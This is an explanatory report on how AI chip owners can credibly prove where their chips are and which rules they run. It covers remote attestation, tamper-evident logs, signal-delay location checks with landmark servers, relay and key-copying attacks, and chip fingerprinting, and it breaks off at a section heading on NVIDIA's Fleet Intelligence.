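# Credible location-aware commitments: how a device proves it will follow rules about place, and how auditors check that it did

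## What a device has to prove, and the basic tools for proving it

A location-aware commitment is a promise that a device will do certain things only in certain places. Regulators, rival states and customers ask for such promises about AI chips, cloud servers, drones, radio transmitters, machine tools and lorries. The promise is credible when somebody with good reason to doubt it can check it without relying on the owner's word. Most of the tools for checking come from computer security: signed reports from the hardware, records that reveal later changes, and casings that react when someone opens them.

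AI chips in Malaysia are a current example. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to get a US licence before sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within those countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's stated reason is diversion, in which a chip is exported to Malaysia on paper and then sent elsewhere, most often to China. Within two weeks, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained that Malaysian authorities could hardly enforce the rule because they had no proper records of who the chip customers were. The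 News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia has asked Washington for the customers' names.

Suppose a firm holds a licence for a few thousand chips in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The licence allows the chips to run large AI jobs, such as training a new model, only in that building. Even if the firm intends to comply, it still has to convince an official in Washington who has never met it and has seen other firms break such conditions. The firm is the prover, the official is the verifier, and whoever examines the evidence afterwards is the auditor.

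### The rule and the four questions

A location-contingent rule *r* assigns to each place *x* a set *r*(*x*) of actions the chip may take there. In the example, *r*(Johor data centre) = {idle, small jobs, large jobs}, and *r*(anywhere else) = {idle, small jobs}.

The map needs a value for "location unknown", because signals fail and owners can block them. If a chip whose location is unknown may carry on as before, the owner's easiest way around the rule is to unplug the cable that carries the location check, but if the chip must stop, a network fault idles expensive hardware. The map must also account for location checks returning an area rather than a point. A cautious rule allows only what is permitted everywhere in that area. For a chip in southern Johor, a check accurate to 100 kilometres returns an area that includes Singapore, so the chip may do only what is also permitted there. A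 check that imprecise also cannot support a condition that names one building.

The firm keeps its promise over a period *T* if, at every moment *t* in the period, the chip's action *a*(*t*) belongs to *r*(*x*(*t*)). The official in Washington sees neither the action nor the place. What arrives is a statement of the rule, a stream of reported locations and a record of jobs. To get from these to the conclusion that the firm kept its promise, the official has to believe four things:

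- the chip runs the stated rule;
- nobody can change the rule before *T* is over;
- the location that feeds into the rule is the true one;
- the record leaves nothing out.

Each of these four beliefs can be false while the other three hold. An accurate location is of little use if the owner can rewrite the rule overnight, and even a rule that nobody can change will permit forbidden actions if someone feeds it false coordinates. To compare designs, it helps to merge the two beliefs about the rule and add a question about the checker, which gives four questions: is the rule fixed, is the location true, is the record complete, and who can check? The last question matters because evidence that satisfies the manufacturer may be useless to a rival government.

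### Why anyone should believe the promise

A promise that the firm could break tomorrow, unseen and at no cost, tells the official only what the firm would like the official to think. It becomes credible when breaking it is impossible, or costly, or likely to come to light. A line of arithmetic puts the three together. Let *G* be the firm's gain from breaking the rule, *C* the cost of getting round the safeguards, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

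*G* > *C* + *pF*.

Suppose the gain is $20 million, the workaround costs $2 million and the penalty is $60 million. The promise holds only if the chance of detection is at least 30%. If nobody can get round a safeguard, the workaround cost *C* is infinite. The official must also be able to estimate these quantities, because a secret safeguard may stop the firm without reassuring anyone.

The technology supplies only part of the right-hand side of the inequality. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates three components of an international agreement on AI: the rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical means of verification and enforcement. Without the institution, *F* is zero even when violations are detected. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) review ten checks that detect violations but do not by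 themselves enforce anything. They argue that a check can be worth having even if a determined smuggler can beat it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. The inequality clearly supports this, but it also implies that the same check may deter a small reseller and have no effect on a government with a large *G*.

The inequality also shows why reporting a location is weaker than being bound by it. A chip that reports its position raises *p* but does not change *C*. If the Johor chips turn up in Shenzhen and accurately report their location, they keep computing while the official looks for a remedy. Remedies against foreign resellers are slow or partial. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties by itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment and an extradition through the Department of Justice. The owner may also switch off the reports.

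A chip that is bound by its location will not run the large job. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips of this sort, with a sealed processor that enforces rules, and they mention chips that would operate only if they could verify that they were near trusted landmarks. They argue for enforcement inside the chip on the grounds that deterrence fails with terrorist groups, which are indifferent to punishment, and with powerful states, which can resist it. For both, *F* is close to zero, so only *C* is left.

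Reporting, however, is much closer to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software that locates a chip by timing its replies as feasible in the near term, and classes versions with strong tamper resistance as research and development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location, anti-tamper hardware and enforcing usage restrictions as three separate open problems.

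### Remote attestation

The standard tool for showing which rule a distant device runs is remote attestation, in which the device signs a report stating which hardware it is and which software it has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general model. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards. The procedure for the Johor chips would go like this.

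1. At the factory the manufacturer gives each chip a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate vouching that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program in read-only memory computes a hash of the next program before launching it. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and a change anywhere in the data gives a different fingerprint.) That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the software that contains the location rule. No program may alter the fingerprint that its predecessor took of it.
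3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints and the nonce together with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.
6. The verifier acts on the result.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the firm could record one good answer, load different software and send the recording whenever Washington asked. The final step is also essential. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, stresses that attestations do not improve security at all if the verifier merely files them where nobody looks. The verifier needs something to grant or withhold depending on the result.

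NVIDIA's chips already support most of this. NVIDIA lists six kinds of thing that its graphics processors measure, including the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state at start-up and the driver's microcode. The company signs the approved values and publishes them through its own service. The output described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes one field for whether the nonce matched and another for whether the measurements matched. NVIDIA does not describe any of the six as a location, so this kind of attestation could show US officials that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not which country it is in. Establishing the country requires distance limits calculated from signal timing.

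Verification depends heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, certifies its key and defines what counts as approved software. Intel describes a set-up with two independent verifiers, its own service and NVIDIA's, but it too checks the graphics processor against values that NVIDIA stores. This may satisfy an American regulator, but presumably not a Chinese one.

The choice of cryptography also affects who can trust the proof. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes a less demanding form of attestation for very small controllers, in which the device and the verifier share a secret. The device derives a one-time key from the secret and the nonce, and uses it to compute a keyed hash of its own memory. This convinces the verifier but need not convince an outside auditor, because the verifier holds the same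 secret and could have produced the answer itself. A signature avoids this problem because only the device can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

The same paper points out that a correct fingerprint shows only that the right program is in memory. The program may never have run, may not have run to the end, or may have been swapped between use and checking. The fingerprint also does not authenticate the program's output. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built VAPE to address this. It ties an output to one complete, undisturbed run of a particular program, and they formally verified its design. VAPE added about 2% to the registers and 12% to the logic cells of a simple microcontroller. This overhead is small, but the design is for processors with a few kilobytes of memory, and the result does not carry over directly to a data-centre chip.

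Attestation also covers only one moment. To believe that the rule will still be there next month, the official needs to know who can replace it. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes the dilemma for software in secure hardware generally. A developer can seal the code so that nobody, including the developer, can change it, even to repair it. Or the developer can allow updates and have the hardware keep a permanent history of the fingerprint of every version it has run. Users then learn of every change, and can inspect the new code if the developer publishes it. Only sealing the code guarantees that the rule stays the same, but nearly all software has faults that need repair, so most practical designs allow updates. The official therefore needs to know whose signature an update requires. If the firm in Johor can sign one alone, its promise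 means very little because it can replace the rule itself.

### Certification before sale

Certification is older than attestation. Before a product goes on the market, a laboratory tests whether it does what the standard requires and issues a certificate for the model. (This certificate concerns a design, while the one in step 1 above concerns a key.) The laboratory's finding covers a particular version of a type of device on the day of the test, while attestation covers an individual device at the moment of attestation.

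A certificate and attestation cannot replace each other. With only a certificate, the official knows that a sound version of the location rule exists but cannot tell whether the Johor chips run it. Attestation identifies exactly which program the chips have loaded, without showing whether that program is sound. The Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash, or fingerprint, is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. It proposes that a vendor either undergo one thorough audit that all customers can rely on or publish the software for anyone to inspect. It adds that fingerprints alone offer no protection against a state that compels a cloud provider to install a compromised version, because they would be the fingerprints of that version.

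An update that changes even one line of code produces a new fingerprint, which the old certificate does not cover. A regulator can require a new examination of every update, which leaves known faults unfixed in the meantime, or accept the vendor's word for small changes.

### A location log in five entries

Attestation and certification concern the rule. The basic tool for the record is a log in which any later change is visible. For example, one Johor chip might only report, without being bound by a rule, and write one log entry a day.

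| Entry | Day | Location | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Monday | Johor | large job |
| e₂ | Tuesday | Johor | large job |
| e₃ | Wednesday | outside Malaysia | large job |
| e₄ | Thursday | Johor | idle |
| e₅ | Friday | Johor | large job |

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it. For entries e₁ to e₅ and a hash function H, the fingerprints are h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), h₄ = H(h₃, e₄) and h₅ = H(h₄, e₅). The last fingerprint depends on every entry and on their order.

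Suppose the firm deletes Wednesday's entry. An auditor who recomputes the chain matches h₁ and h₂, but then gets H(h₂, e₄) for Thursday, which differs from the stored h₄. The firm could hide this mismatch by recomputing every value after the gap, which would leave four entries that are consistent with one another. The chain would then no longer end in h₅, but the auditor can detect this only with a copy of h₅ that the firm could not alter. The chip therefore has to send its latest value, signed, to someone outside the firm at regular intervals. If the firm controls the log and the signing, then before the next delivery it can rewrite anything recorded since the last one. The auditor also needs the outside copy to detect entries missing from the end of the log, because the first four entries alone form a valid chain ending in h₄.

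A Merkle tree uses the same function and saves a lot of work when logs are long. The firm hashes each entry separately to get l₁ to l₅, then combines the hashes in pairs: A = H(l₁, l₂), B = H(l₃, l₄), C = H(A, B), and the root R = H(C, l₅). To confirm that Wednesday's entry is in the log, an auditor who holds R needs that entry and three hashes, l₄, A and l₅, from which the auditor rebuilds B, C and R. For a log of a million entries, about twenty hashes are enough, and the firm does not have to reveal the other entries, which may well be commercially sensitive. The root on Thursday evening was C, so an auditor who kept C needs only l₅ on Friday to confirm that R extends the old log and that no earlier entry has changed. If the firm drops Wednesday's entry, the remaining four give the root H(A, H(l₄, l₅)), which does not match R.

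A log with this property is append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but nobody can alter or remove an old one without detection. The log's operator could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing each auditor a different one. Dauterman and colleagues deal with this by having several separate pieces of secure hardware each hold a copy, so a user can query them all and compare the answers.

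These methods protect the entries in a log, but they can't show that the chip failed to write one. If the firm switches logging off on Wednesday, the chain runs from Tuesday to Thursday with correct links, valid signatures and matching roots. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring an entry at fixed intervals, so that the firm has to explain any gap, or by preventing the chip from starting a large job until it has logged it. Both measures work only if the software actually enforces them, which has to be checked through attestation. Neither covers a chip that is on nobody's list, which is the Malaysian minister's complaint.

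A false reading passes just as easily. If the chip is in Shenzhen but its location input gives Johor, the log will permanently record Johor. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues warn that a compromised controller can forge what its sensors measure. Their method binds a reading to the program that took it, which defeats malicious software on the device. It can't stop a false signal from outside, because even an uncompromised program will accurately record what it receives. Stopping that attack requires protection in the signal itself, such as satellite broadcasts that carry proof of their origin.

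### Casings that show tampering and casings that react to it

Everything so far depends on the private key staying in the chip. Someone who opens the package and copies the key can sign any location, fingerprint or log from anywhere, and the signatures will be valid.

A tamper-evident casing, such as one with a seal or brittle coating, shows afterwards that someone opened it. The key inside survives the intrusion, so the protection depends on an inspector who checks the casing and can tell the original seal from a good copy. If inspectors visit once a year, a thief may be able to use the key for most of a year before anyone notices. In the inequality, tamper evidence raises *p* by an amount that depends on how often someone inspects the casing.

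A tamper-responsive casing reacts to an intrusion as it happens. In Petrie and colleagues' design, sensors in the enclosure trigger a circuit that wipes the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its claims. The circuit can optionally also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the chip. The next time the official sends a nonce, the chip can't return a valid answer, so the official can detect the problem without anyone travelling to Johor. This raises *C*, because the attacker must now get past the sensors before they trigger the circuit.

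The drawback is that mistakes become expensive. A jolt in transit or a faulty sensor can destroy the identity of a working chip, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that even one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. Owners will also not want a self-destruct circuit that a foreign government could trigger remotely. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the processor that handles the rules, so that no remote command can reach it. They want the enclosure to withstand attack by a state. They are confident that some variant of the design is feasible, but expect that early versions may compromise on security.

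## Signal-delay checks on where an AI chip is

A chip's attestation looks the same whether it comes from Guangzhou, in southern China, or from Johor, but the official in Washington can check where the chip is by timing its answer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, works out this idea for AI chips. It also considers having the chip report a satellite position, or inferring its position from internet addresses and nearby wireless networks, but both are too easy to fake. Researchers have imitated satellite signals with about $200 of equipment, and another researcher fooled a network-based check for less than $120. Satellite signals also don't pass easily through the walls of a data centre.

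Timing requires a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange close to the one in attestation, except that the landmark also times it. The landmark starts a clock when it sends the nonce and stops it when the signed reply arrives. It then converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

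The owner has to cooperate, if only by letting the messages through the firewall. IAPS presents the method as a way for owners to prove a claim about where their chips are, and says that it would not let anyone track a chip unilaterally. The firm in Johor would use it to show that its chips have not gone to China.

### From a delay to a distance

Let *d* be the distance between landmark and chip, and RTT the round-trip time. Light travels at *c*, about 300 km per millisecond, in empty space. In glass fibre it manages about two-thirds of that, so the signal's speed is κ*c* with κ ≈ 2/3, or about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to cover the distance twice, and the chip needs some time *s* to sign. So

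RTT ≥ 2*d*/(κ*c*) + *s*.

Since *s* cannot be negative, *d* cannot be larger than

*r* = ½ · RTT · κ*c*.

The chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Cryptographers call this kind of check distance bounding, after a protocol that Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented in 1993.

Suppose one of the Johor chips answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 ms. The chip is then within 200 km of Singapore. This rules out Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 km away, because an answer from there would take at least about 26 ms, even with a perfectly straight cable and an instant signature.

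The value of κ assumes that the signal travels through fibre. A radio or laser link runs at nearly the full speed of light, so a very cautious verifier would set κ to 1. This makes little difference in the example, because the radius grows only to 300 km and a chip in Guangzhou would still need more than 17 ms to reply. It matters more for a chip with a mediocre connection, because a 50% larger radius is more likely to reach a forbidden country. IAPS suspects, after some experiments with real delays, that with κ = 1 the check might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

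The check also counts the time the chip spends signing as travel time, so a signature that takes 3 ms adds 300 km to the radius. Brands and Chaum avoided this with a protocol in which the two sides exchange single bits very quickly while the clock runs, and the prover signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

### What a slow answer means

A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, because the owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. But the machine's operator can delay a reply for as long as it likes, so a slow reply is consistent with almost any location.

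IAPS illustrates this with average delays measured between data centres, assuming that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. For a chip in Tokyo, the delay is 4.665 ms each way, which gives a radius of 933 km and makes China implausible. If the Japanese buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 ms each way and the radius to 4,848 km, a circle that contains all of Japan and most of China. The check then cannot confirm that the chip is still in Japan, but it does not prove smuggling either, because an honest owner with a bad connection would get the same result.

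IAPS therefore suggests that the regulator assume a chip may be in a forbidden country if its answer takes longer than a set number of milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues favour the same pessimistic assumption. Under the location rule *r*(*x*), a late answer counts as "location unknown", and no answer should too. Owners gain nothing by adding delay, but some honest owners will face undeserved questions.

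How many depends on the local network. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. In the formula, 356 ms gives a radius of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement does not rule out any location.

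Repeating the measurement reduces the error from congestion. Every disturbance adds time, so the fastest of many answers is closest to the true travel time and gives the tightest valid bound. A later implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* like the IAPS report, suggests keeping the fastest of about 20 pings. If the answers take between 2.1 and 9 ms, the landmark uses 2.1 ms and gets a radius of 210 km. The plan, which draws on interviews with seven professors, also proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious ones. Repetition cannot remove the delay added by an indirect cable route, so the verifier needs a better-placed landmark to reduce it.

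### Combining landmarks

Timing a chip's reply to one landmark places the chip within a circle around that landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. For example, suppose that landmark A is at kilometre 0 on a straight line and landmark B is at kilometre 500. If the chip answers A in 3 ms, it is within 300 km of A, and if it answers B in 2.6 ms, it is within 260 km of B. The chip must therefore be between kilometre 240 and kilometre 300.

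Now suppose that the host adds 2 ms to every answer it sends to B. B's radius grows to 460 km, and the overlap runs from kilometre 40 to kilometre 300. The overlap locates the chip less precisely but still contains it. A host can't exclude the chip from the overlap by adding delay, as long as the verifier treats each delay only as an upper limit on distance.

Many methods of locating computers go further and treat the delay as an estimate of the actual distance. A host can then shift its estimated location towards a place it chooses by slowing some answers more than others. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that this could move an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

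Calibration involves a similar trade-off. In the later *Location Verification for AI Chips*, landmarks ping one another over known distances, and a curve fitted above about 95% of the observations converts delay into a maximum distance. The curve allows for the usual detours, so the circles shrink, but they are no longer guaranteed to contain the chip. Suppose that ordinary traffic in some region covers only 50 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. Calibration then converts a 4 ms reply into a maximum distance of 200 km, but an owner who leases dark fibre, a private line free of other people's traffic, could get the same 4 ms from nearly 400 km away. The plan describes this attack as expensive and likely to show up in other checks. IAPS, however, thinks that leasing such a line would not be much of a challenge for a determined adversary, and that many of them probably have one already.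 Dark fibre does not defeat the uncalibrated formula, because light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one.

The uncalibrated formula is hard to use near borders. IAPS gives the example of Kaliningrad, a piece of Russia about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk must receive the chip's reply in less than 1 ms, including the time to sign it, and an honest chip in Gdańsk could easily take longer. If the landmark uses a calibrated curve instead, a leased fibre between the two cities might let a chip in Kaliningrad pass as one in Gdańsk. IAPS very roughly estimates that the fibre would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

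Precision therefore depends mostly on how densely the verifier places its landmarks. A chip 300 km from the nearest landmark cannot answer it in under 3 ms, so that landmark's circle is never smaller than 300 km. Overlaps with other circles can narrow the region, but long routes usually make those circles even larger. According to the implementation plan, Kohls and Diaz achieved errors of around 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe, and Sheng and colleagues did so with 450 in the United States.

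Showing that a chip is outside China takes far fewer landmarks. A landmark can clear a chip whenever the signal delay shows that the chip is closer to the landmark than any forbidden territory is. IAPS expects several landmarks to be enough for each of South America, Africa and Australia, because restricted countries are far away. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, it expects to need roughly one for each major city or subregion.

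Adding landmarks also gives an attacker more computers to take over. A captured landmark can report a shorter delay than it measured, which a chip owner cannot achieve by tampering with the connection. IAPS cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. IAPS is therefore wary of putting landmarks inside China, although they would improve precision there. O'Gara and colleagues point to a protocol by Sheng and colleagues that still works when a certain share of the landmarks is corrupt.

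### Costs and the H100 prototype

In 2024 IAPS expected that at most a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, with a total below $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate much higher costs of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware.

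The difference comes from both the number of servers and their price. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which gives exactly the higher cost range. The upper figure of 500 servers is close to what precise worldwide coverage would need, which AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts at fewer than 500 landmarks. The extra money presumably pays for precision that a simple test for "not in China" doesn't require.

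Even the highest estimate of the network's cost is small compared with the smuggling trade the network is meant to police. AI Frontiers mentions one shipment of smuggled chips worth more than $100 million, which would pay for the most expensive version of the network for eight years. The verifier may not have to buy servers, since a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chip ran its landmarks on servers rented from Google, according to Transformer.

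That demonstration is the main evidence that current AI chips can take part in the exchange. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype successful but rudimentary. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a US bill on location checks, also refers to working H100 prototypes and says the method locates a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). None of these accounts gives the delays measured, the number of chips or the result for a chip in the wrong place. The 50-mile figure is plausible where landmarks are dense, but it should not be read as a test result. NVIDIA has since built its own tool, which times replies to NVIDIA-run servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

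The method also cannot locate chips until someone has installed them and connected them to a network, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often divert chips in transit. A regulator who knows when the Johor chips should come online could at least investigate those that never do. This requires a register of chips and their declared locations. IAPS also recommends a register because a smuggler would then have to obtain chips registered close to where they will really be in order to pass the check.

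### Measurements on rented chips

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports measurements made from the position of a customer who rents an AI chip from a cloud company and wants to check, without help from that company or NVIDIA, that the chip is at the advertised site. Alpay and Alpay timed messages between each rented machine and computers at known places, drew the circles with κ ≈ 2/3, and tested the advertised site along with a list of false ones, which they call decoys. A site fails if it lies outside any of the circles.

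| Rented machine | Landmarks with a usable time | Smallest circle (radius) | Fit to the claimed site | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | continental scale only | 9 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The Sofia run shows how little the method achieves when answers are slow. Alpay and Alpay tried 48 landmarks and got times for 30 of them. The smallest circle was 3,168 km, which means that even the most useful answer took about 32 ms. The circles excluded nine distant decoy cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not the tenth, Reykjavik. (Alpay and Alpay count eleven decoys, but their list includes Sofia itself.) To settle on Sofia, they relied on the Bulgarian registration of the internet provider and on the network's local connection point, the kind of evidence that IAPS considers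 easy to fake. The rented machine also appears to have done the timing itself in this run. A dishonest host could report shorter times, so a check on an untrusted owner has to do the timing at the landmark.

For the B200, one of NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips, Alpay and Alpay reversed the direction. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, called probes, that volunteers host around the world. The machine did not answer ordinary pings, so the probes timed a connection to one of its open ports. Of the 169 probes that got an answer, one reported a time of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered position. Its owner had most likely registered the wrong location. Alpay and Alpay looked for the place that agreed with the most circles and discarded that probe. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre.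 The nearest probe got its answer in 0.79 ms, which gives the 79 km circle.

The V100, an older chip, had no reliable probe that close. Its nearest one gave a radius of 298 km, so the result was coarser even though almost the same number of probes took part. Adding one probe in the next town would have improved the result more than adding a hundred on other continents.

The perfect scores against the decoys are less impressive than they look, because the decoys in the Sofia list are major cities around the world, and distant ones such as Sydney are easy to reject. A smuggled chip may be a few hundred kilometres from its declared location, and the radii are a better guide to whether the method would detect that. Alpay and Alpay also simulated no attacks, so the results describe a host that does not interfere.

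RIPE Atlas gives each measurement a public number, which Alpay and Alpay store with the result, so anyone can download the same times and recompute the region. A rival government that distrusts landmarks run by NVIDIA or the US government could check the result itself. It would still have to trust the probes' registered positions, and discarding outliers works only while few probes are bad.

### Relays and copied keys

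All these measurements locate the machine that answers, and the licensed chip may be somewhere else. Suppose the firm moves its chip to Guangzhou and leaves a small computer in Johor to answer the landmark in Singapore. If the small computer forwards each nonce to Guangzhou for signing, the round trip adds about 26 ms, and this delay exposes the relay to the landmark.

The firm does better if the small computer can answer on its own, and any computer can answer a plain ping. The chip in Guangzhou can even receive a challenge itself over another connection and get the answer from a machine still in the permitted place. The signature is meant to prevent this, since a stand-in without the chip's private key cannot produce a valid one.

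As with attestation, the protection fails if the owner copies the chip's key. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the owner could then load the key onto another chip near the landmark. The distance bound would be correct for that second chip but not for the original. The relevant cost *C* is the cost of extracting a key. A smuggler would have to pay it for each chip, since each has its own key, but one machine in Johor might then respond to the landmark on behalf of hundreds of chips in China.

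James Petrie, a chip security specialist, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's documents place the key on the silicon, where it is very small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel (2026) are more worried. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, they note that NVIDIA did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip, and they list focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract the key. A government laboratory has such equipment, but a small reseller probably does not.

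The server's ordinary processor is another weak point, because most AI chips cannot run the exchange with the landmark themselves and rely on it to do so. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* says this processor must only pass on messages that the chip has signed. If the processor could copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely, the owner could fake the chip's location without physically extracting the credentials from the chip.

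### Identifying a chip by its physical timing

Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same design. If a program can measure these differences, the verifier can recognise a chip without relying on a stored secret. Alpay and Alpay propose this as a defence against the stand-in, as do Tee and Happel, and both proposals use only software.

Alpay and Alpay's program measures how many clock cycles each of the chip's processing blocks needs to fetch data from different parts of memory. The resulting map of delays depends on how the blocks and the memory are connected. On an RTX 5090, a desktop chip, the map hardly changed during six hours at full load. Across 358 snapshots, the delay for a typical block varied by 0.09 cycles, against an average of around 350. A related test tells generations of chips apart. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and fetching data across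 the join takes 30 extra cycles. The V100 shows no such division, so a cloud company would find it hard to pass off one chip as the other.

To test whether the map identifies an individual chip, Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. A classifier assigned every block to the correct chip, even after they removed differences in average speed and spread. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 blocks and different amounts of fast memory, so the perfect score may only show that the two models differ. A verifier needs to distinguish chips of the same model. The firm in Johor could keep one B200 to answer checks for a hundred that it has sold, and all of them would have the same general layout. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this limit and cite earlier research as evidence that chips of the same model differ measurably.

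They also say that the fingerprint closes the relay gap, because a stand-in cannot reproduce the enrolled chip's map. Their measurements do not quite support this. The RIPE Atlas probes timed a connection to an open port, while a separate program on the chip produced the map. A machine at the claimed site could answer the probes and forward the customer's session to a chip in another country. Both the location and the map would look right, since nothing in the procedure forces them to come from the same place. A map that stays the same is also easy to record, so a host that controls the machine might replay it after the chip has left.

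Tee and Happel's design addresses both problems, at least in theory. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs a fingerprinting program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and stores the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark sends the chip one of the unused seeds and times how long the fingerprint itself takes to come back. An old recording is useless because the chip has to run the program with that seed to get the right fingerprint.

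The program makes the chip's processing blocks race to update a shared counter. In each round, one thread (a single strand of the computation) in every block waits for a time that depends on the seed, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the race. The order varies from chip to chip, and the numbers from all the rounds together form the fingerprint. Tee and Happel arrived at this version by trial and error because the chips' inner workings are proprietary.

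The fingerprinting test used 24 rented H200s of the same model, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every chip, or 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record, and the other two were matched to the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 98.5%. A further test on eight chips and 16 seeds confirmed that a new seed gives a clearly different fingerprint.

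This is evidence that chips of one model differ, but picking the best match from 24 is easier than the job in Johor. The closest match is always one of the registered chips, even if the chip that answers was never registered. A regulator would therefore need a cut-off for rejecting poor matches, but Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differ a lot. With a strict cut-off, the regulator would wrongly accuse honest owners, but loosening it might let a substitute chip pass. Tee and Happel did not test whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature, and a chip exported to Malaysia will go through all three.

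Registration would also take the factory more than eleven hours per chip, because one check a day for five years uses up about 1,800 seeds, and each seed needs eight runs of 2.9 seconds. The verifier would then have to keep the stored results secret, because anyone who obtained them could answer in the chip's place.

The length of the run causes a more basic problem. The landmark now measures the travel time plus the 2.9 seconds that the program takes, so any error in its estimate of the run time becomes an error in the travel time. Moving a chip from Johor to Guangzhou adds about 26 ms, which is less than 1% of the run. An owner who made the program 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip (running it above its normal clock speed), could hide the entire move. Tee and Happel name overclocking and uneven run times as threats, but their experiments measured how well fingerprints match,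 not how steady the run time is. To locate a chip to within 100 km, the landmark would have to predict the run time to within one part in 2,900, on hardware that the owner controls.

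## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require non-US neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets owners show BIS which chips they have and where they are. Congress may add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill within days. The Act would have the US government require some check against diversion on most advanced AI chips that go to data centres abroad. Neither measure would stop a chip from working if it ended up in China.

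### From optional software to a condition of supply

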